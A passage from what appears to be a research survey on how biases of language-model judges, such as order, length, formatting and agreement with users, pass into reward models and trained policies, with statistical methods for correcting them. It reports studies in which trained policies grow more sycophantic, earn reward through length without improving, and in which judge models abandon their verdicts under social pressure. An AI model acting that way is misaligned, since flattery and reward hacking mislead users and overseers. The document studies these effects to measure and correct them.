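As before, let a judge's log-odds for answer A be *q* + *a* (the true difference in quality plus undeserved credit for a feature), with *p* added when A comes first and subtracted when it comes second. If the order is random, the reward model learns from the average of the two cases:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(q + a + p) + \sigma(q + a - p)\right]$$

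Here σ converts log-odds into a probability. As when a developer averages the two orders, the same answer stays ahead but the gap shrinks. For close pairs, it shrinks by the factor

$$k = 4\,\sigma(p)\,(1 - \sigma(p))$$

which is 0.79 if *p* is 1 and 0.42 if *p* is 2.

If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, multiplying every reward by *k* has the same effect as raising β to β/*k*. With *k* at 0.42, the policy behaves as if the penalty were 2.4 times as strong, so it moves in the right direction but not as far. The developer can compensate by lowering β, but the need for more labels is harder to avoid. Measuring a shrunken gap equally well takes 1/*k*² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many if *p* is 1 and 5.7 times as many if *p* is 2.

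The order effect shrinks *a* along with *q*, so it doesn't protect against an attribute bias. All this assumes that the responses are shown in random order, because a fixed order can turn the order effect into a preference for one model's style.

### A preferred feature counts as quality

Suppose the judge gives every answer with a bulleted list an excess credit *c*. The reward model learns to score such answers *c* points too high. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus β times its distance from the starting model, or reference model. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The best possible policy has an exact formula:

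$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The policy π* multiplies the reference model's probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward *r*. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

Now compare two answers that are identical except that one has a list. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, show that moving a credit of *c* into the reward multiplies the odds of the answer with the feature by

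$$e^{c/\beta}$$

If *c* is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the factor is *e*⁵, about 148. A credit of 0.5 reflects a mild preference, since the answer with the list would win only 62% of otherwise equal comparisons. But if the reference model used lists in 10% of its answers and quality didn't depend on them, the optimal policy would use them in 94%.

Training on preferences works because the same exponential applies to real quality. But the bias toward lists and real quality count equally in the reward. An answer with a list that is worse by 0.4 still has a total reward 0.1 higher than the better answer without one, and at this β its odds against the better answer rise by a factor of 2.7.

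For a feature that varies by degree, such as length, the optimal policy has a different average from the reference model. If the reference model's answer lengths follow a normal distribution and the reward rises by *c* for each standard deviation of extra length, the average length rises by *c*/β standard deviations. With *c* at 0.05 and β at 0.1, it rises by half a standard deviation. The judge's preference would be very hard to detect in the labels, since an answer one standard deviation longer would win 51.2% of otherwise equal comparisons.

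Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that when training optimizes only weakly for reward, a feature becomes more common if, among the reference model's own answers, those with the feature get a higher average reward than those without, and less common if they get a lower one. Only labels that compare an answer with the feature to one without it can create this gap, which depends on the average log-odds of preferring the answer with the feature. A judge could prefer lists 55% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs and still produce no gap in their favour, if it preferred them only 5% of the time in the tenth.

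Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Public reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled *N* answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-*N*. As *N* grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

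### Why training can miss the optimum

The formula describes unlimited training of a model that could represent any policy. As Shapira and colleagues point out, real reward models learn from a finite number of comparisons, and limits on computing power and model capacity constrain the policy. Developers also stop training after a set number of steps, often well before the policy stops changing. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers the policy produces. If the reference model uses a feature once in a million answers, the policy may never produce an example to reinforce, however much credit the feature would earn.

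A feature also has little room to spread on prompts where the reference model almost always or almost never uses it. Best-of-*N* can only pick from the answers it samples. If 10% of answers have the feature, about 19% of sets of 16 will contain no answer with it, so the best of 16 will have it at most 81% of the time.

Training can also go wrong in ways that are hard to predict from the labels, because the policy moves towards answers that the judge has rarely or never assessed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares policies trained with small Qwen3 judges. When the small judge did not reason before scoring, its scores for the policy rose quickly, while those from a much larger judge dropped to a very low level. When the small judge did reason, the larger judge's scores peaked higher and then fell as training continued, though by less.

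### Swapped choices and corrupted labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied unreliable preferences in people, language model judges and reward models. In the first experiment, 50 online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of the choices, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected, and asked why it was better. People missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original 2005 experiment, people choosing between photographs of faces missed 87% of swaps.

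People made their original choices with both answers in view, and a developer would have stored those choices, so the 91% is not an error rate for labels. In 34.5% of the swaps, the worker's explanation described the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered it without objecting to the swap. In another 21%, the explanation drew on the swapped answer, and most of the rest were too vague to trace to either answer. The experiment shows that many people will defend a preference they didn't express, so an explanation collected afterwards is poor evidence of why someone chose an answer.

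Wu then gave fifteen language models 200 pairs each. After a model chose an answer and gave its reasons, Wu thanked it for preferring the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false report in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. Some models seem to have caught the error by checking it against their reasons. When the first reply contained only the choice, acceptance rose significantly for four models, and for DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false report.

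Social pressure changed models' choices far more often than a false report did. The social-pressure message described the model's choice correctly, then said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time. That figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error mixed the two manipulations for the other two. A judge that labels each pair in a single call doesn't receive such a message, but the risk applies when developers ask a judge to review its verdicts or let another model argue with it.

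In the third experiment, which comes closest to training, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of Anthropic's 160,800 human preference pairs and trained reward models on the result. The reward margin is the average amount by which the preferred answer outscores the rejected one on unaltered test pairs. For a model with 86 million parameters, the margin fell by half when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and for one with 2 billion, it fell by half at 32.6%. Accuracy fell less sharply. In the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

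Some of this shrinkage in margins is what a sound reward model should produce, although Wu presents it as damage that the usual accuracy check misses. Suppose an answer should win 95% of the time, a lead of 2.9 in log-odds. If 16.3% of labels are swapped, it wins only 80% of the time in the data, a lead of 1.4. A model that fits these labels well will halve its margin but still rank the two answers correctly. (The larger model kept more of its margin than this calculation predicts, so the calculation is only a rough guide.) A developer can offset much of a uniform shrinkage by lowering β, as with a random order effect.

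Errors that fall on particular pairs are more worrying. Wu again swapped 30% of labels, this time choosing either the clear pairs, which had the largest margins, or the close pairs, which had the smallest. Swapping the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, while swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, 40% of verdicts differed from those of the clean model after the close pairs were swapped, compared with 23% after the clear pairs were swapped. Order effects also change more verdicts on hard pairs, so they may do similar damage. But Wu reversed every close pair, whereas an order effect that decides close pairs at random gets about half of them wrong. Random decisions remove the information in those pairs instead of inverting it, so the experiment probably exaggerates what an order effect would do.

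The reward models trained on corrupted labels also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped. Label noise can therefore make a reward model rely more on a surface feature, even when the noise is unrelated to that feature.

Finally, Wu used the reward models for best-of-*N* selection, with up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The gain in quality shrank as corruption rose and vanished when half of the labels were swapped, because labels swapped half the time are random. With every corrupted model, the selected answer's score also rose as *N* grew, but the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of eight even if the scores are random. A developer therefore can't use the reward model's own score as evidence of improvement.

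Wu measured quality with a "gold standard", the reward model trained on the unswapped labels. If the original labels favoured long answers, the gold standard did too, and the experiment could not count that bias as harm. Wu simulated the corruption and did not train a policy, so these results show only how reward models respond to swapped labels, not the effects of any judge's actual biases.

### Which errors spread to new prompts

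Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained policies in 814 reinforcement learning runs with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The policies learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned half a point. These are direct rewards instead of preference labels, but the question of which errors the policy picks up is the same.

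Grading errors without a pattern affected the policy's answers only on the training questions. In one test, the grader rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it rewarded 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions, so the policy had memorised which wrong answers were rewarded. On new questions, the grader rewarded 35% to 36% of the policy's wrong answers, the same as chance.

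Label errors tied to one kind of question did spread to new questions of that kind. Strict judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly answered twelve such questions among the 750 in the training set. Yue and Vance set the verdicts on those twelve by hand and took the other rejections from a judge at a fairly lenient threshold. On new questions about former-state capitals that the model had known before training, the trained policy refused to answer 5% when they accepted all twelve answers and 90% when they rejected all twelve.

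The policy also separated the two categories more sharply than its judge did. One strict judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained with that judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. The formula predicts this kind of amplification, but it occurred only for former states, where the judge rejected most answers. For present-day states, the policy was far less strict than the judge.

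Yue and Vance also tested the effect of a judge's bias towards yes or no by changing the probability of "yes" that counted as acceptance, while keeping the judge the same. At the default threshold, a Qwen judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, and policies trained with it learned to answer every question. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when it was trained with the answer key instead. At a strict threshold, Llama gave almost no wrong answers but refused many questions it could have answered.

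Errors spread across all kinds of questions can still do harm if they go in one direction. On one dataset, matching text against the answer key wrongly rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers, and Llama then learned to refuse 70% of new questions. If a uniformly strict judge were comparing two answers in a preference pair, most of the effect of its strictness would cancel. Here the policy could either answer or refuse, and the errors affected only answers, so they did not cancel.

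### Length and formatting

The effect of length bias on policies has been documented the longest. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 studies by Singhal and colleagues and by Park and colleagues that linked biased rewards to wordier policies under reinforcement learning and DPO. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still lists exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common way policies get high rewards without improving.

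Reward models have changed since those early studies, and a developer can no longer assume that they favour long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model had to choose between a correct solution and a wrong one, with the correct solution either at its normal length of about 171 words or padded to 477. An older model chose no better than chance when the correct solution was at its normal length, but usually chose it once it was padded. Several newer models showed the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong solution over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

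*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model's formatting preferences with those in its training labels. When only one of two answers in the training data had a list-like structure, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. The researchers also rewrote answers so that little but the structure differed, and models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time.

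The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily show amplification. A reward model always ranks the higher-scoring response first, so even if the extra score it learned to give lists exactly matched a 65.5% preference, it would still rank the list first in every otherwise equal pair. People also preferred structure in the rewritten pairs about as often as the reward models did. Stronger evidence that reward models exaggerate surface features comes from the study's results across all five features it tested, which were structure, length, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's verdicts and at −0.12 with people's.

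Ferrara and colleagues measured length and formatting in policies trained with DPO on labels from 227 people. These people favoured much longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting about equally, at roughly 73% each. After training, the smaller of the two main policies (0.5 billion parameters) went from 289 tokens per answer to 385, and the larger (8 billion) went from 310 to 378. The share of answers with Markdown hardly changed, rising from 58% to 62% in the smaller policy and from 56% to 57% in the larger, which is within the range of chance.

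If the whole preference for Markdown had become reward, the optimal smaller policy would have used Markdown in at least 79% of its answers for any β up to 1. The policies did absorb some of the preference. The scores implied by their probabilities predicted people's choices nearly seven points better when the two answers differed in formatting than when they didn't. Behaviour may have changed little because most prompts already determine whether the model uses Markdown. The measure may also have missed some of the change, because it counts only whether an answer has any Markdown and so wouldn't register an increase from one bold word to ten. A biased reward may therefore not change the policy visibly, so an unchanged policy doesn't show that the labels were unbiased.

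Those labels came from people. For labels from a language model, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares two DPO policies, one trained on preferences from GPT-4o and the other on a rule that the larger model's answer is better. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer. The paper considers GPT-4o's known preference for long answers the likely cause, though the extra text may have been useful in some answers. In one of Yue and Vance's experiments, a judge's preference for full sentences doubled the length of Llama's answers, and Llama correctly answered a third of the questions it had been getting wrong. When judges rewarded long answers, policies also wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs that tested this.

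Labels can also be biased when a rule replaces the judge. If the rule always prefers one model's answers to another's, any consistent difference between the two models predicts the label perfectly. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that length gave DPO such a shortcut for pairs of Qwen and Gemma models. For a pair of Olmo 2 models whose answers were similar in length, bold text and other formatting marks provided the shortcut. These shortcuts were associated with worse performance after training.

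Penalising the feature can also make the policy's answers worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty for each token. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open trivia questions right. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. In a test by Ferrara and colleagues, a strong length penalty cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share containing Markdown to 70%, which was higher than with ordinary DPO. A developer who corrects for length should therefore also measure formatting, confidence and accuracy in the policy's new answers.

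### How far researchers have followed each bias

| Bias | Followed to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Policy | Longer answers in most tests |
| Formatting | Policy | Present in the implied scores, little change in answers |
| Agreement with the user | Policy | More agreement where the reward favours it |
| Leaning towards yes or no | Policy | Too many wrong answers, or too many refusals |
| Several criteria in one call | Policy | No clear effect |
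| Answer order | Label | Random swaps imitate it in reward models |
| Wording of the instruction | Label | Yorke offers only hypotheses about training |
| Earlier scores | Label | Unknown |
| Rating scale | Label | Unknown |

The result for several criteria in one call comes from Zhang and colleagues' rubric experiment.

In theory, the biases in the last four rows should do little harm if they don't depend on what the answers contain. But they may depend on it, for example if a new instruction changes how often long answers win, or if an earlier score appears only with revised drafts. A simple test would be to have one judge label the same pairs twice, with only the order or wording changed, then train a policy on each set of labels and compare the two policies' answers. Kern and colleagues' experiment on the layout of labelling forms did something similar with human labellers and hate-speech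 classifiers.

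## Can a judge's bias be estimated from its labels, or averaged away across judges?

A developer can try to remove bias from existing labels without collecting new evidence, either by fitting a statistical model with a separate term for the bias or by using several judges in the hope that their biases cancel. A bias term works well for order effects if the developer saved the order of the answers. It fails for a preference such as length, because the developer can estimate from the labels how judges differ in that preference but not how much of it they share. Averaging over judges removes the differences but leaves the shared preference in the labels.

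### Response style as a separate quantity

A person who ticks the highest box on a questionnaire may agree strongly, or may just like the ends of scales. Survey researchers separate the two by giving each respondent one number for the trait and another for the style. Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger (2026), in *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models*, explain how to fit such models to a scale with six boxes, numbered 0 to 5. If θ is a person's level of the trait and η is their liking for the end boxes, then

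$$P(\text{box } k) \propto e^{\,\alpha k \theta + \eta e_k + d_k}$$

where $e_k$ is 1 for boxes 0 and 5 and 0 for the others. For each statement, α measures how strongly the answers depend on the trait, and $d_k$ measures how popular box *k* is in general. A high θ pushes a person towards the top box and a high η pushes them towards both ends, so a researcher with answers to enough statements can tell them apart.

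Meiser and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to 477 people's answers to eight statements about how well they monitor their own thinking. The estimates of trait and style were only weakly correlated. The model moved the trait scores of people who favoured the end boxes closer to the average, and those of people who avoided them further from it. It could not include acquiescence because the questionnaire had no reversed statements.

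Reversed statements make it possible to estimate acquiescence, but not always to correct for it. In *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021) simulated respondents with known true scores, then added a term to their model for each person's general tendency to agree. The model fitted the answers much better with this term, but its estimates of the true scores did not improve.

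One of their illustrations suggests why. On a scale from 1 to 4, a person low on the trait gives favourable statements 1.4 on average and unfavourable ones 3.6. If acquiescence makes this person agree with the favourable statements too, the averages become 3.4 and 3.6. Subtracting the general lean of 3.5 leaves a difference of 0.2 between the two kinds of statement, when the true difference was 2.2. A model that includes this lean can fit the contradictory answers without recovering the original answers that acquiescence replaced, so a good fit is weak evidence that a model has corrected a bias.

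### Swapped pairs reveal the order effect

For a judge, the order effect corresponds to the response style, and the quality of the answers corresponds to the trait. Davidson and Beaver added an order effect *p* to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977. The log-odds of choosing A are then $r_A - r_B + p$ when A comes first and $r_A - r_B - p$ when it comes second. Swapping the answers changes only the sign of *p*, so *p* is half the difference between the two log-odds.

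The developer doesn't even need the judge's probabilities. Choosing the first slot twice means choosing A when A comes first and B when B comes first. If the two verdicts are independent, the gap between the answers cancels:

$$\frac{P(\text{first slot twice})}{P(\text{second slot twice})} = e^{(r_A - r_B + p) + (r_B - r_A + p)} = e^{2p}$$

The ratio is the same for close pairs and easy ones, so the developer can count over the whole dataset. If a judge chooses the first slot in both orders for 90 pairs and the second slot in both orders for 10, *p* is half the natural logarithm of 9, or about 1.1.

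*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves exactly when comparisons determine the order term *p*, the amount added to the log-odds that the model shown first wins. Showing a pair in both orders is the simplest case, but a loop of unswapped comparisons can also be enough. Suppose each of three models has a single score $r$, and the judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. When the log-odds from the three comparisons are added, the scores cancel and leave 3*p*. With only two models and X always first, the developer can learn $r_X - r_Y + p$ but can't separate quality from position. The loop depends on each model having the same score on every prompt, so showing the same pair of responses in both orders is safer.

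Showing a judge a small share of the pairs in both orders can be enough to correct for its order bias. Cai and colleagues took five judges with clear order effects and kept both orders for only 5% of the pairs. A ranking method that ignored order then predicted human votes much worse, while the version with an order term stayed stable.

Modelling the order term also avoids the shrinkage caused by averaging over both orders. For close pairs, this shrinkage is by the factor *k* = 4σ(*p*)(1 − σ(*p*)). *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how strongly each of 18 judges responded to differences in quality. The estimate for Llama 4 Scout rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when its order term was added. The factor closely predicted the shrinkage in the 15 judges for which it could be calculated.

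Ignoring order can therefore make a capable judge look insensitive. On one dataset, Mixtral 8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges for sensitivity without an order term and 15th with one. A developer who used the first ranking to drop the three least sensitive judges would have dropped Mixtral by mistake.

The order term also improved predictions of the judges' own verdicts on new prompts, reducing a standard measure of error by 14% to 23% on four datasets. The gain was much smaller when Liu and colleagues used the resulting scores to predict human votes, where the error fell from 0.569 to 0.560. A judge may still disagree with people after its order effect is accounted for.

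The same term can be used in reward-model training. If the developer saved the answer order with each label, the loss can add *p* to the score gap when the chosen answer came first and subtract *p* when it came second. This also reduces the number of labels needed. For close pairs, the order effect then multiplies that number by 1/*k* instead of 1/*k*², which is 2.4 instead of 5.7 if *p* is 2.

Order effects vary with the task and the prompt, so the developer should estimate *p* separately for each task and prompt. On news summaries, *BayesJudge* reports an order term of −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a strong preference for the second slot. The model chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders for one pair. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, estimated +0.05 for the same model on factual answers,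 which is almost no order effect.

### Why a term for length fails

Xu and colleagues tried the obvious next step, a term for a feature of the answer:

$$\text{log-odds of A} = r_A - r_B + c\,(x_A - x_B) \pm p$$

Here *x* is 1 for a wordy answer and 0 for a terse one, and *c* is the excess credit the judge gives for wordiness. If we raise the score *r* of every wordy answer by 0.3 and lower *c* by 0.3, all the predicted verdicts stay the same, so we can't use any set of verdicts to tell the two versions apart. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't help, because a wordy answer is wordy in either position.

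Tests on 48 sets of verdicts from real model judges confirmed this. Whatever the value of *c*, refitting the scores restored exactly the same fit. The sets ranged from 240 to 6,320 comparisons, and having more comparisons did not help.

Statistical software may still return an estimate of *c*, because many methods assume that *c* and the scores are probably small. The software then treats any part of the apparent quality that correlates with wordiness as bias, which amounts to assuming that wordy answers are no better than terse ones on average.

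When that assumption holds, the correction can work well. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers in which the extra words added no content, and used Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts to find the best five. The correction raised the share of those five that they found from 50% to 82%. But on real summaries, where people scored longer ones higher, it lowered the share from 52% to 43%.

The developer can supply the missing information by writing a terse and a wordy version of the same content. Both versions have the same quality, so the judge's preference between them measures *c* directly. The verdicts on these pairs did determine *c*, but the developer still has to know, independently of the judge, that the extra words add nothing.

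A judge's preference for its own model family raises the same problem. Liu and colleagues show that if all the judges and answers come from two families, the verdicts can't separate favouritism from real differences in quality.

### A bias term inside DPO

BA-DPO, which Ferrara and colleagues published in September 2026, adds an attribute term to DPO. The developer declares an attribute that a program can detect, such as one answer being at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Each annotator *k* then gets a number $c_k$ that represents their excess preference for the attribute.

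If *u* is the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, ordinary DPO minimises −log σ(*u*). BA-DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma(u + c_k \Delta)$$

where Δ is 1 if only the chosen answer has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 if both or neither do. Training adjusts the policy and the biases together. With every $c_k$ at zero, BA-DPO is ordinary DPO.

The extra term changes how much each label moves the policy. In DPO, a label's weight is σ(−*u*), which is 0.5 at the start of training, when *u* is zero. In BA-DPO, it is σ(−*u* − $c_k$Δ). If an annotator's bias towards long answers is 1.0, a choice of the longer answer starts with a weight of 0.27, because the bias already explains much of that choice, while a choice of the shorter answer starts with 0.73. If this annotator picks the longer answer 73% of the time, the two kinds of label cancel out and don't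 push the policy towards longer answers overall. Pairs of similar length keep their usual weight.

Ferrara and colleagues then prove what the labels can determine. Suppose Ann and Ben judge the same pair many times. Ann picks the longer answer 73% of the time (log-odds of 1.0) and Ben picks it 62% of the time (0.5). These are three of the possible explanations:

| How much better the longer answer really is | Ann's bias | Ben's bias |
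|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Ann's bias is 0.5 higher than Ben's in every row because both judged the same answers, but the labels don't determine how large either bias is. According to the theorem, this holds for any number of annotators, as long as pairs that differ in the attribute link them all, directly or through other annotators. The labels determine every difference between biases, but raising the value of the attribute and lowering all the biases by the same amount leaves every predicted choice unchanged. If all the annotators favor longer answers, we therefore can't tell from their labels whether longer answers are better or the annotators share a bias toward length.

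Unfortunately, the common level is the part that matters for the policy. The policy is trained without information about who made each choice, so it can learn only what the judges share, not that Ann likes length more than Ben does.

The developer therefore has to choose the common level. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as frequent as it was in the reference model, which treats the annotators' shared preference as bias. The policy could in principle have absorbed this preference, but in the experiments the bias terms absorbed most of it. Ferrara and colleagues say this is due to how training proceeds, since the loss itself favours neither outcome.

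The other option is to set a target, such as using women's names in half of all signatures. Shifting the common level by *c* multiplies the odds of the attribute by *e*^(*c*/β), so a developer can calculate the shift needed to reach the target. Length has no obvious target.

### How much bias BA-DPO removed

Ferrara and colleagues first introduced biases into a dataset by adding signatures to the answers and simulating 60 annotators who, on average, favoured names typical of women and names typical of Black Americans. Before training, the smaller of two policies signed with a woman's name half the time. The probability rose to 0.96 with DPO but was 0.55 with BA-DPO. Across both kinds of name and both policies, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift caused by DPO, without lowering the scores a reward model gave the answers after the signatures were removed.

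This is close to the best case for the method. The simulated annotators followed the same formula that BA-DPO assumes, a signature does not affect quality, and the default choice of level was right because the reference model was nearly balanced.

On labels from 227 real annotators, BA-DPO removed 45% to 51% of the length that DPO had added to answers. The rest isn't necessarily bias, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

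The small DPO policy's scores predicted people's choices 13 percentage points better on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs, a sign that it had learned the preference for longer answers. This gap also gives some idea of whether a correction went too far. BA-DPO reduced it to two points or less. A direct length penalty removed 77% to 89% of the added tokens, but the gap became −4 points and the policy favoured shorter answers.

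All of these annotators were simulated or human. The loss does not require human annotators, so a developer could treat each model judge as an annotator, but Ferrara and colleagues did not test this. With one judge, the labels would provide no information about its bias, and the estimate would depend entirely on the developer's choice. With several judges, the labels would show only which ones favor the attribute more than others. Xu and colleagues interpret their estimates for 15 model judges as relative in this way. Llama 3.1 8B favored wordiness more than Claude Haiku 4.5 did (+1.78 against −0.50), but the starting assumptions determine where zero falls.

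### Nine judges, about two votes

Using a panel of judges doesn't remove the common level of bias either. Suppose three judges give longer answers an excess credit of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in log-odds. Averaging their log-odds cancels the differences between the judges, which could have been estimated from the labels anyway, but leaves a credit of 0.5.

Survey researchers face a similar problem with interviewers. Each interviewer's manner affects all of their interviews, so 50 interviews by one person carry less information than 50 by different people. If *n* measurements have equally large errors and every two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* times that of a single measurement. They are therefore worth

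$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Even a correlation of 0.02 cuts 50 interviews to the equivalent of about 25. For judges, the measurements are their votes on the same pair:

| Judges | ρ = 0.08 | ρ = 0.20 | ρ = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
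| 100 | 11.2 | 4.8 | 2.2 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.3 when ρ is 0.44.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found this correlation among nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models judged 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench. For each model, Kohli recorded a 1 where its verdict differed from the benchmark's answer and a 0 where it matched. He averaged the correlations between these lists across all 36 pairs of models and put the result into the formula, which gave 1.99 effective votes. The majority verdict was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single model. In a simulation where the judges kept their error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right 99.5% of the time.

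Kohli found much the same on three sets of questions about what one statement implies about another, where the reference was the majority view of 100 people. The nine models together were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. Hard questions cause more errors for everyone, so some correlation is inevitable. But when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions that people had found similarly difficult, the average correlation on the main set fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explained only a small part of it. Ten human labels per question were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of only about 0.08 to 0.16.

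Choosing judges from different companies helped less than one might expect. The three highest correlations on the main set were between models from different companies, including 0.60 between Claude and Gemini. Asking the models to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46.

More elaborate ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. One of them, the Dawid–Skene method from 1979, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without knowing the right answers. It assumes that the judges err independently once the right answer is fixed, so it can produce the wrong answer when judges share an error. On the main set it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. Across all four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

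The models in this panel are no longer the newest, and current ones may make different errors. A panel can still make sense when the developer doesn't know which judge is best, since finding out requires pairs with known answers. But three to five judges provide most of the benefit of nine.

The share of votes is also a poor guide to how certain a label is. On the main set, all nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. A developer who turns a nine-to-nothing vote into a soft label close to 1 would be training the policy on a label far more confident than the votes justify. Estimating the right confidence again requires known answers, because judges that agree may all be right or may share a mistake.

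## How far can a small set of human labels correct a large set of model labels?

Model judges can share a preference that their own labels won't reveal, however many there are, so a developer needs outside evidence, usually human labels, to remove it. A few hundred human labels can correct an overall figure, such as how often the longer answer wins. If the judge agrees well with people, adding its labels can make the estimate about as precise as one from twice as many human labels. Researchers have also improved policies by applying the same correction in training, though the tests on language models used artificial biases. The correction brings model labels into line with human ones, so any bias in the human labels remains.

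### Correcting one percentage

Suppose a judge prefers the longer answer in 68% of 10,000 pairs. The developer draws another 500 pairs at random from the same source, and both the judge and people label them. On these pairs, the judge prefers the longer answer 70% of the time and people prefer it 60%. The judge's figure is ten points too high, so the corrected figure for the large set is 68 − 10 = 58%. This is below the people's 60% because, by chance, the judge preferred the longer answer slightly more often in the 500 pairs than in the 10,000.

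Let $\hat{Y}$ be 1 if the judge picks the longer answer and 0 if not, and let *Y* be the same for a person. With *N* pairs in the large set and *n* in the small one, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{Y}_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (Y_j - \hat{Y}_j)$$

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published it in 1976 for surveys that have cheap information, such as census records, about a whole population and an expensive measurement for only a sample. Machine-learning researchers introduced the same calculation in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), and *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the two formulas are identical.

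The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the human-labelled sample measures the judge's average error whatever causes it. The developer doesn't even have to suspect a preference for length. This requires that the 500 pairs be a random sample and that people's verdicts be the right standard.

### When a poor judge makes the estimate worse

An estimate can be right on average and still be imprecise. If the judge and people disagree on a share *d* of pairs, the judge's average error is *b*, and the judge picks the longer answer in a share *p* of the large set, the standard error is

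$$\sqrt{\frac{d - b^2}{n} + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

In the example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points if the judge and the humans disagree on 15% of pairs, and 2.5 points if they disagree on 30%. The 500 human labels alone give a standard error of 2.2 points, so the corrected estimate is less precise than the human labels alone once disagreement passes about 24%. This happens even though the judge's average error is ten points in every case, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel in the average but still add noise.

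The developer can reduce the damage by giving the judge's labels a weight λ:

$$\text{human share} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's share in the large set} - \text{judge's share in the sample})$$

Setting λ to 1 gives the difference estimator and its estimate of 58%, while setting it to 0 ignores the judge and gives 60%. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, so the developer can choose the one with the smallest standard error. At 30% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.36, which gives an estimate of 59.3% and a standard error slightly below that of the human labels alone. At 15% disagreement, the best weight is 0.70 and the standard error falls to 1.6 points.

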